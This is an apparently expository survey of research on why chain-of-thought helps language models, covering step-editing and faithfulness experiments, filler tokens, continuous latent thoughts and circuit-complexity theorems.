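In about half of the 2,616 failures, the model took a shortcut. In one problem, it had to multiply 7967 by 1000. Editing a carry changed the next digit as expected, but the model still gave the correct result for the line, apparently by copying 7967 and ignoring the digits it had just written. In another 767 failures, the model made a mistake when adding the partial products, so we can't tell whether it had used the edited value.

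A high success rate is likely because the model was trained only on this procedure, and the carry was correct in every training solution. A general-purpose model also trained on examples of people correcting their mistakes might fix a wrong carry.

### Values without words

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on multiplication steps with words such as "carry" and "Result of" removed, leaving only numbers and symbols. It did about as well as a model trained on the full text. The layout was always the same, so a number's position was enough to show what it stood for.

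Next, they replaced the numbers in each small multiplication with a single latent token, which carries a vector instead of a word. The vector has 20 entries, ten for the digit and ten for the carry. For 65, the entries for digit 5 and carry 6 are 1 and the rest are 0. A learned matrix converts this vector into an input for the model's first layer. Accuracy was almost the same as with written digits.

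They repeated this with another task, finding the path through a grid of numbers that has the largest sum, moving only right or down. The written steps fill in a second grid, where each cell holds the best sum so far:

best sum = number in this cell + the larger of the best sums above and to the left.

When latent tokens replaced these sums, accuracy fell by 9 points on one grid size but otherwise held up fairly well. So a model can use an intermediate value in a form that no one can read, as long as the value returns to the first layer. These tasks depend on the content of the steps rather than their wording.

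The model can do only a limited amount of work between one stored value and the next. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring cells of the grid, the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding for each token, instead of one. It still handled sums of one or two digits, but its accuracy on larger sums fell to nearly zero. Writing a value down therefore helps partly by dividing serial computation into pieces small enough for one pass, so the text and computation explanations overlap here.

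### Wrong steps in the examples

An early result seems to show that the steps needn't make sense. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the solved examples in a few-shot prompt to make their reasoning invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid one calculates 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39. It still ends with the correct answer, although the 6 isn't in the problem.

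They tested several kinds of altered examples on 800 GSM8K problems with an OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-002.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Numbers and sentences in shuffled order | 23.1% |
| Steps about an unrelated problem | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid reasoning steps gave 81% of the accuracy that valid examples gave. The model already scored 15.4% without any steps, so the invalid examples produced about 73% of the improvement that valid ones did.

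This result is consistent with the text explanation, because the model didn't imitate the bad reasoning. When it reached the right answer, the steps it wrote for the new problem were almost always valid. The examples seem mainly to have shown the model what kind of reply to write, much as amplifying feature 8629 made Llama start a solution.

The unrelated examples provide some support for the text explanation. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the solutions the model wrote after seeing these examples, and 15 were about something other than the question. Accuracy with these examples was lower than with no steps at all, as one would expect if the model were relying on its own irrelevant text. Examples matter less for models with more training in CoT. None of the alterations made a significant difference to Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to write steps for these kinds of task.

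### Search records from the wrong maze

Altered training data are a harder case for the text explanation. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, the models wrote a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

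f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the number left to the goal. A cell 5 moves from the start and an estimated 7 from the goal has f = 12. The record lists each cell with these numbers when the algorithm finds it and again when it finishes with it.

For some models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the record of a search through a different maze. They used two sets of 500,000 training mazes, one with branching corridors and no loops, and one with randomly placed walls. The table gives the percentage of new mazes for which each model found a valid path.

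| Training mazes | Search records in training | Same kind of maze | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | Shuffled | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as the others in all of these tests. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, didn't change this. On corridor mazes, it raised accuracy to 99.5% for the model trained on shuffled records and 89.6% for the one trained on correct records. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, which already had general training.

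So a model can benefit from learning to write steps that are unrelated to the problem. The extra tokens may let it do more computation, as the computation explanation predicts. Learning to write the records may also teach it something general about mazes, such as how coordinates relate to neighbouring cells. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the models differ in what they learned and nobody edited their records while they solved a maze.

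For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that the models trained on correct records ignored them. When the model trained on corridor mazes found a valid path, its record was also valid 97.7% of the time. For the model trained on random walls, this share was 81.1%. After reinforcement learning, it fell to 43.4%, while accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. But one illegal move makes a whole record invalid, so an invalid record may still contain mostly correct steps.

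When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled share grew. Perhaps a model that sees mostly correct records learns to rely on them, and the few wrong ones then mislead it. If all the records were shuffled, it presumably would not learn to rely on them.

### Cutting and corrupting a solution

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of edits to a model's own solution. The Anthropic researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut off its chain of thought after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

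One question was what percentage of people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied 24% by 30% to get 7.2%. When the 24% in its solution was changed to 20%, it calculated 6%. But 6% wasn't one of the options, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

The table shows five of the tasks. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the solution or inserted a mistake.

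| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied heavily on its steps for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that it relies on them more when it is less able to do the task without them. But across all the tasks, how much the model relied on its steps was a poor predictor of how much CoT helped. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only one point.

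The model may have corrected an inserted mistake, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it ignored the mistake. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because the model generated the rest of each solution with some randomness.

The researchers also had a model reword the steps, to test whether the benefit comes from information hidden in particular phrasing. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests it doesn't. Removing words from the multiplication steps also had only a small effect. Together, these results narrow the text explanation to the information in the steps.

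### How many steps affect the answer

Reasoning models write much longer solutions, and many of their sentences may do little. To measure the effect of each sentence, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to its numbers, or deleted the sentence if it had none. They then ended the solution at that point with "The final result is" and measured the probability of the answer that the model had given after its full solution. They did this both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score of a step s is

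score = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ),

where y is the model's full-solution answer, C is the earlier steps, and the marks ′ indicate altered versions.

In the apple problem, altering the step "3 + 6 = 9" while the earlier steps are intact might lower the probability of answering 9 from 0.98 to 0.90 (the probabilities here are invented). If the earlier steps are altered, the same change might lower it from 0.70 to 0.20. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.08 + 0.50) = 0.29. The second comparison matters because intact earlier steps can make up for an error in this one.

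The researchers call a step decorative if it has almost no effect, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

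Some decorative steps were checks that began with words like "Wait" and repeated a calculation the model had already finished. But most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, which seems to conflict with the multiplication results.

The way the score is calculated could explain much of this conflict. It measures the probability of the final answer immediately after a step. After the first of ten necessary steps, a model forced to answer may have almost no chance of being right, whether or not that step is correct. The step would then score near zero even though every later step depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

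Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that many steps are unnecessary by deleting some of them. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions mostly preserved its accuracy on MATH, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The shortened solutions may often have kept a late step that states the result, which would make answering easy. But when they trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions, its own solutions on MATH shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. That model had to solve new problems, so it can't have relied on a result already stated in a solution it was given.

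### Making a model use a step

Whether a model uses a written step depends partly on the model's hidden states. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the end of high-scoring steps and subtracted the average for steps with a score of zero. They then added the difference to the hidden states at every token of an altered step that the model had been ignoring. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this steering turned 55.0% of correct answers on one set of competition problems into wrong ones, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 17.6% and 3.5%.

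The researchers reported the best layer in each case and counted any wrong answer, so steering may have changed some answers by disrupting the calculation. Disruption is a harder explanation to apply to another test, in which they used solutions where an error in the earlier steps had misled the model despite a correct later check. Steering the tokens of the check restored the right answer in about 51% of cases at best.

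Steering also increased attention to the step by 193% on average. The text stayed the same, so these results suggest that internal states help determine which written information affects the answer. The steered model still needed the check to be in the text, so the results don't show that the states contain the answer.

### Correct steps, wrong answers

A model can also write a correct step and then fail to use it properly. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that CoT works by reproducing patterns from training and fails when a problem departs from them. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA.

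Each problem asks for two operations in a row, with the result of the first as the written step. The models got every solution entirely right on combinations they had trained on, but only 0.01% right on a combination they hadn't seen. After training on the other three combinations, a model asked to move the first letter to the end twice always wrote the correct intermediate string (BCDA) but almost never the correct answer (CDAB). It seems to have applied the operation that had followed the first one in training.

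Conversely, a correct answer can follow from steps that don't match the problem. Replacing the letters and moving one gives OPQN in either order. Models trained on only one order gave the right answer for the other order every time, but always with the wrong intermediate string.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same tasks produced similar trends, and the models trained from scratch had up to 3 billion parameters. The usual objection, that the models were small and trained from scratch, is therefore now only partly true. The narrow training seems a bigger problem. Two operations give only four combinations, so training on three of them does little to push a model toward a general rule for following instructions. A model quickly learned the unseen combinations once they were added as about 0.015% of the data.

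They also give a mathematical bound on the error for new problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data.

B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and once Δ reaches 0.5 it is at least B, which the error can't exceed anyway. Perfect performance on new combinations would be consistent with the bound, so the evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

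### Values the model can't otherwise keep

Written steps matter most when they store a value that the model needs later and can't compute or hold internally. In the multiplication experiment, the model used an edited carry in a calculation it couldn't do in one pass, but ignored its written digits when it only had to multiply by 1. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested likewise relied most on its steps in algebra, where it did worst without them. They also found that larger models relied less on their steps in most tasks, perhaps because those models could do more without writing.

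*State over Tokens* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for this view. It describes the written tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one cycle to the next, and argues that their role needn't match their meaning in English. An arithmetic carry, for example, could be stored as a digit, a latent vector or, in principle, a word that means something else to a reader.

This explanation doesn't cover every benefit of CoT. The models trained on shuffled search records improved greatly, even though those records contained no correct description of the maze. Unless the records stored useful values in some unrecognised form, the improvement must have come from the training itself or the additional computation.

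## Keeping the computation and removing the words

If CoT helps because writing gives a model more computation, providing that computation without words should help too. Researchers have tried filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which give the model extra positions to compute in. They have also tried continuous thoughts, where the model's last hidden state becomes the next input directly, without first being turned into a word.

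| Between question and answer | Extra computation | Results return to the first layer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct prompting) | No | No | No |
| Filler tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Continuous thoughts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row adds one property to the row above. If filler tokens beat direct prompting, extra computation can help by itself. If continuous thoughts beat filler tokens, returning results to the first layer matters. If written steps beat continuous thoughts, the words matter. The experiments seldom separate these properties so clearly, because the models often need special training to use anything other than words.

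### A chain of permutations

A model can do only a limited amount of serial computation in one pass through its layers. When it writes down a result, that result returns to the first layer as input, so the model can continue the computation in another pass.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied this with chains of permutations (rearrangements) of five items. The instruction "2 3 1 4 5" means that the new row starts with the items now in second, third and first place, in that order, and the last two items stay where they are. Here is an invented chain of three instructions.

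| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 1 4 5 | 2 3 1 4 5 |
| 1 2 4 5 3 | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 5 |

Suppose a model is asked whether the row ends in its original order. Here it does, but if the first two instructions were swapped, it would end as 3 2 4 1 5, so the model can't find the answer by counting how often each instruction occurs.

A model that writes the row after every instruction needs only one update per step, as with the iteration head. A model that answers directly has to combine all the instructions in one pass. It could save layers by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, since two successive rearrangements are equivalent to a single one. Eight instructions would take three rounds, and a thousand would take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

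Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the intermediate rows could solve the task well.

These models also had more informative training data, so the researchers trained others to predict the intermediate row at each instruction without getting it back as input. The new models saw the same intermediate results in training but still failed, which is good evidence that feeding the result back into the model matters, apart from what the model learns from seeing the steps. On addition modulo 7, which is easier to do in parallel, shallow models trained this way did well unless the list was long.

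### What the theorems establish

The theory behind these experiments compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain where each gate needs the output of the one before. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1.

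Li and colleagues proved two main results about transformers with a fixed number of layers that round every number to a fixed number of bits:

- Without CoT, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰. For long enough lists, it can't even tell whether the number of 1s is odd.
- With T steps of CoT, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, provided that T grows no faster than a power of the input's length n and the hidden states grow in proportion to log n.

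The proof of the second result uses one token per gate. Suppose a circuit applies NOT to input 1, then AND to the result and input 2. If input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate. At the next position, attention fetches that 1 and input 2, the feed-forward network applies AND, and the model writes 1 again. Li and colleagues describe writing the value as resetting its depth to zero, because the next gate can use it from the first layer.

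A very short chain of thought doesn't help much in theory. If a model writes only log₂ n tokens and each is 0 or 1, there are just n possible chains. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the consistent one, so the extra depth it needs doesn't grow with n.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the effect of length more finely. They compared transformers with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write one symbol at a time. If t(n) is the number of CoT steps allowed for an input of length n, then

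TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

In words, t steps of CoT are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. They also proved upper limits.

| Steps of CoT for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most those that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All that a machine with a fixed set of states can solve, including chains of permutations |
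| Up to some power of n | Exactly those that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps up to some power of n |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. They also point out that the last row may require an impractical number of steps. For a 1,000-token input, n² steps is already a million.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. To prove what CoT makes possible, they also assume that each attention head spreads its attention equally over the positions it selects, that no position attends to itself, and that a layer can normalise a chosen part of the hidden state. The upper limits don't depend on these three assumptions. The claim that chains of permutations are impossible to compute without CoT depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the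 class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log n.

The overall picture has not changed since. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without CoT place them inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited CoT can simulate any Turing machine.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. Li and colleagues allow different parameters for each input length. The impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out a 32-layer model solving a word problem with eight operations in a single pass, or merging a thousand permutations in ten rounds.

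The theorems also support the computation explanation less than they might seem to. According to that explanation, the tokens' content doesn't matter, but both proofs depend on the model writing the right value at each step. Those values can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, so the proofs don't require language.

### Dots add width but not depth

The dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. The longest chain of dependent operations is therefore the same length for ten dots as for ten thousand. A computer could process the whole row at once, since the tokens are fixed in advance.

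Dots let a model do more work in parallel. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a task called 3SUM. The model gets a list of items, each made of several digits, and has to determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items work, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. One way to solve the task is to add every pair and look for a third item that completes it. None of the pair sums depends on another, so each dot can handle one pair. In one layer, the dot attends to two items and adds them, and in the next, it looks for a matching third item. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. More generally, n^k dots are enough to give each combination of k items from a list of n its own position.

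Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of six items, the models learned the task with or without filler dots. On lists of 12, they scored 100% with dots and 66% without, even though the models without dots made five times as many passes through the training data. On an easier task about pairs, accuracy was 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps. For these tasks, extra computation alone gives most or all of the benefit of CoT.

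However, the models learned to use the dots only under particular training, in which half the examples contained dots and the other half listed the pair sums in writing. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71% on lists of 14 items, roughly the same as models without dots. When the written steps were serial, with the model checking the second digit of a triple only if the first digits added up to zero, eight of nine models couldn't use dots, and the ninth seemed to need very few.

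Most worked solutions in ordinary text are serial in this sense, since each line uses the one before. This may be why the row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried didn't help. Lanham and colleagues also found no benefit from dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots, but that later ones might.

### Filler tokens in frontier models

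Some later models do benefit from extra text in the prompt, without special training. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on two-hop and three-hop questions without CoT. When he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop and from 5% to 7% on three-hop. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. For comparison, Greenblatt reports that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly.

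Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found similar gains in large open models, including DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). Kimi K2.5 was trained to reason, but the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning. The table gives percentage accuracy without filler, then with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
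| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – | – |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 | 39 → 48 |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 | – |
| Chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 | 31 → 46 |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet all worked about equally well, but scrambling the same tokens lowered scores by about 10 points on the Mozart task. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. The solved examples in the prompt also contained filler, which may have shown the models how to use it. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

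Filler helps most on the chain of equations, even though each operation there needs the previous result. In a simple case, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the question is 3da − 79, so the model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Four operations can fit into one pass through about 60 layers, and DeepSeek V3 already solves 31% of the chain problems without filler. The filler dots seem to make the model more reliable at a calculation it already had enough layers to do.

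The same may apply to two-hop questions. A dot gives the model another position at which to look up Texas. The lookup may succeed in an earlier layer there, which would leave enough later layers to look up the capital.

Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values with a logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the network into token scores. On the atomic-number task, the first number appeared at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, it had usually recalled both numbers but failed to add them, since both still appeared in its hidden states.

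They then tested whether the model uses what the dots contain. They took pairs of questions like the one about Mozart, with the same number to add but different facts, and copied what attention stores at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate tokens, and became the model's answer in 13% of cases. On the chain of equations, similar copying changed the answer in 35% of cases, but only 6% changed to the first question's answer. So the dots carry information that affects the answer, though the model can often still get the answer directly from the question.

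The logit lens also showed how this computation differs from CoT. With 25 dots, the values in the chain of equations appeared in successively later layers, in the same order as when the model answers directly, but spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues warn that this is a visual comparison on a single task, but we would expect this pattern if dots add parallel computation within a single pass and each written step starts a new pass.

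Kimi K2.5 could also write the filler itself. When told to do this instead of reasoning in words, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy on the chain of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 numbers. Writing the dots itself gives the model no extra depth, because the next token is a dot regardless of what the model has computed.

### Feeding hidden states back

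To return results without words, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, developed Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut changes only what the model takes as its next input after computing its last hidden state, h:

- with written steps, next input = e(x), the vector of the token x that the model picks from h;
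- with continuous thoughts, next input = h.

The model has to learn to use such inputs, so Hao and colleagues replaced the written steps gradually. They first trained it on ordinary written solutions, then replaced the first step of each with one or more continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. In the apple problem, the model would first learn to write "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9". After the first replacement, it would compute a hidden state in place of "23 − 20 = 3" and then write "3 + 6 = 9". After the second, it would compute only hidden states before the answer.

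At each stage, the training rewarded only correct predictions of the remaining text. The model could therefore use each hidden state to store whatever was useful for the rest of the solution, without having to encode the sentence that the state replaced.

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a new dataset called ProsQA. Its questions resemble the one about Max the lempus. Each one states which categories belong to which and asks where something belongs, but many paths through the categories don't lead to the answer. When the model wrote its steps, it often followed a wrong path and then invented a link to reach an answer. It made this mistake less often with continuous thoughts.

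Their explanation is that a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one. The model could then explore many paths in parallel and drop the bad ones later, much like breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph. If this is right, not being limited to words gives continuous thoughts an advantage over written steps.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) repeated these experiments and added a second method, CODI. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI trains a model with continuous thoughts both to give the right answer and to match the hidden states of a model that writes its steps. Both methods used six continuous thoughts per question. The table gives Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results in per cent. GSM8k-Aug is a set of arithmetic problems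 with solutions written as equations, and PrOntoQA is similar to ProsQA but easier.

| Model and dataset | No steps | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8k-Aug | 16.8 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| GPT-2, PrOntoQA | 87.9 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 76.0 | 74.2 | 98.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8k-Aug | 30.1 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PrOntoQA | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 93.6 |
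| Llama 3.2 1B, ProsQA | 87.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 99.0 |

The GPT-2 results for Coconut closely match the original results. Coconut does clearly better than written steps on ProsQA and clearly worse on arithmetic. The Llama result for Coconut on arithmetic is less certain, because an earlier study reported 45.3%.

### Whether the models use the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the continuous thoughts are necessary by making each model answer after zero to five of its six continuous thoughts and comparing this answer with its usual one. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer without any continuous thoughts. Models that wrote out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of their text to reach their usual answer.

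This is strong evidence against the parallel-search explanation, at least for these datasets. A search in the continuous thoughts can't explain a model's high score if the model scores just as well without them. The model could still search in the continuous thoughts when it has them, or while it reads the question.

The advantage on ProsQA probably comes from training. Coconut models train on written solutions before they switch to continuous thoughts, while the models in the "no steps" column trained only on questions and answers. Some Coconut models also made more passes through the training data than the models that write their steps.

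Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models to answer in all three ways, so that differences in training couldn't affect the comparison. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, Coconut then did no better than direct answering, and CODI scored within 0.4 points of direct answering. As with the shuffled search records in the maze experiment, the models seem to have learned something about the task from the written solutions that they could use without reproducing the steps.

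On arithmetic, all the models needed at least some of their continuous thoughts, but this doesn't show which property of those thoughts helps. Cutting them short removes both the extra positions and the results fed back into the model. Comparing them with six dots after equivalent training would separate the two effects.

### What the vectors contain

The continuous thoughts for arithmetic often contain the intermediate values of a written solution. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 minutes per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each of GPT-2's continuous thoughts into token scores. The top-scoring token was 30 for an early thought, 40 for a later one and 70 for the last.

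To check this at scale, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens for each continuous thought and searched them for the complete solution. A solution counted as found only if the numbers in each calculation appeared before its result. Depending on the model and the search rules, the search found the solution for up to 65–93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, and less often for those answered incorrectly. Because ten tokens per position leave some room for chance matches, the researchers also ran the same search for solutions to other problems of the same length as a control.

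They also developed a way to find a solution without knowing the expected one. They generated candidate steps from the top tokens, then changed the question and checked whether the tokens changed as expected for each step. This method produced a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

These searches don't test whether the models use the values, but the models need their continuous thoughts for arithmetic, so what those thoughts do is probably related to the solution. The models learned from written solutions, and CODI's training pulls the hidden states towards those of a model that writes its solutions out. A model trained without them might store its results in a less readable form.

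The arithmetic scores suggest that words add little once results can return to the first layer. With GPT-2, CODI matched written steps (42.2% and 41.6%) while using about 12 tokens per problem instead of 31. With Llama, it came within 3.4 points. Zhu and colleagues' latent tokens for multiplication also worked about as well as digits, although the researchers had decided what each token should contain.

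In the models that could answer in all three ways, written steps still did better than continuous thoughts on arithmetic. Language may not be the reason, because the written solutions in this dataset are bare equations. One possible reason is that the written solutions are longer, so the model gets more passes through its layers. Another is that a written 3 is exactly the same input every time, while a hidden state that stands for 3 can be slightly off, and small errors may build up from step to step.

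Newer methods may close the gap. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to vary the number and content of their continuous thoughts outperformed written CoT. As the ProsQA results show, such performance does not establish that the models depend on those thoughts.

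## A direct comparison of text, hidden states and computation

An experiment that adds written steps also adds hidden states and computation, so supporters of different explanations can often claim the same result. Wang's position paper, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (April 2026), proposes a design to prevent this and compares the three explanations on the same models and tasks.

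Wang turns each explanation into a hypothesis about what mainly produces the benefit of CoT, with its own prediction:

- Internal states (H1): a targeted change to the hidden states affects the answer more than a comparable untargeted change.
- Text (H2): changing the relevant content of the written steps has an effect that other text of the same length doesn't reproduce.
- Computation (H0): extra computation, without any particular text or state, recovers most of the gain from the other two.

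### Six versions of one problem

The design has six conditions, or arms. Wang describes them in general terms, and the table shows how they might look for the apple problem.

| Arm | What the experimenter does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Asks for the answer directly | Gives the accuracy to compare the others with |
| Text | Adds "23 − 20 = 3" before the answer | Tests the content of the step |
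| Text control | Adds an equally long remark about the cafeteria's opening hours | Checks whether any text of that length would help |
| State | Copies in a hidden state that stands for a remainder of 3 | Tests the concept without the written digit |
| State control (sham) | Copies in a random vector of the same size | Checks whether any disturbance would help |
| Computation | Adds a row of dots | Checks whether extra computation would be enough |

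Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model solves 20 of 100 such problems in the baseline, 80 with the text and 25 with the text control. It solves 60 with the state, 25 with the sham and 30 with the dots. Extra computation then explains little of the improvement, and the text and internal-state hypotheses both pass their tests. The larger gain from text doesn't decide between them, because we have no common scale for comparing the strength of adding an equation with that of copying a vector.

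Wang therefore also asks when the model settles on its answer, and whether a probe can detect this in the hidden states before it appears in the text. The sham also matters for this kind of evidence. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared Coconut and CODI, the two continuous-thought methods, with control models that lacked the feedback or the staged training. Patterns that earlier work had interpreted as search or arithmetic also appeared in the controls, and they didn't always affect the models' behaviour.

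The computation arm is the hardest to build, for two reasons. Dots add no serial depth, and Brauer and colleagues found that even the order of filler tokens can affect accuracy.

### The experiments and their results

Wang represents each hypothesis with a family of five or six methods rather than just one. The text family includes ordinary CoT, structured scratchpads and written plans. The hidden-state family is mostly forms of steering. The computation family includes taking the most common answer from several attempts, having a verifier rank the attempts, and searching a small tree of partial solutions.

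The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B. Wang used validation problems to choose the best method in each family at each budget, and ran the chosen methods once on the test problems. Wang generated some tasks from four templates: carrying digits, following a path through a graph, planning moves and tracking a value in a program. The others came from existing benchmarks, including HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and GSM8K-Platinum, a revised version of the GSM8K test.

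Wang labelled each setting in advance as "ordinary", "constitutive" or "search-dominant". Ordinary tasks should favour hidden states. Constitutive tasks, which require the written steps as part of the task, should favour text. Search-dominant tasks should favour computation. The table shows by how many percentage points the leading family beat the runner-up at the same cost.

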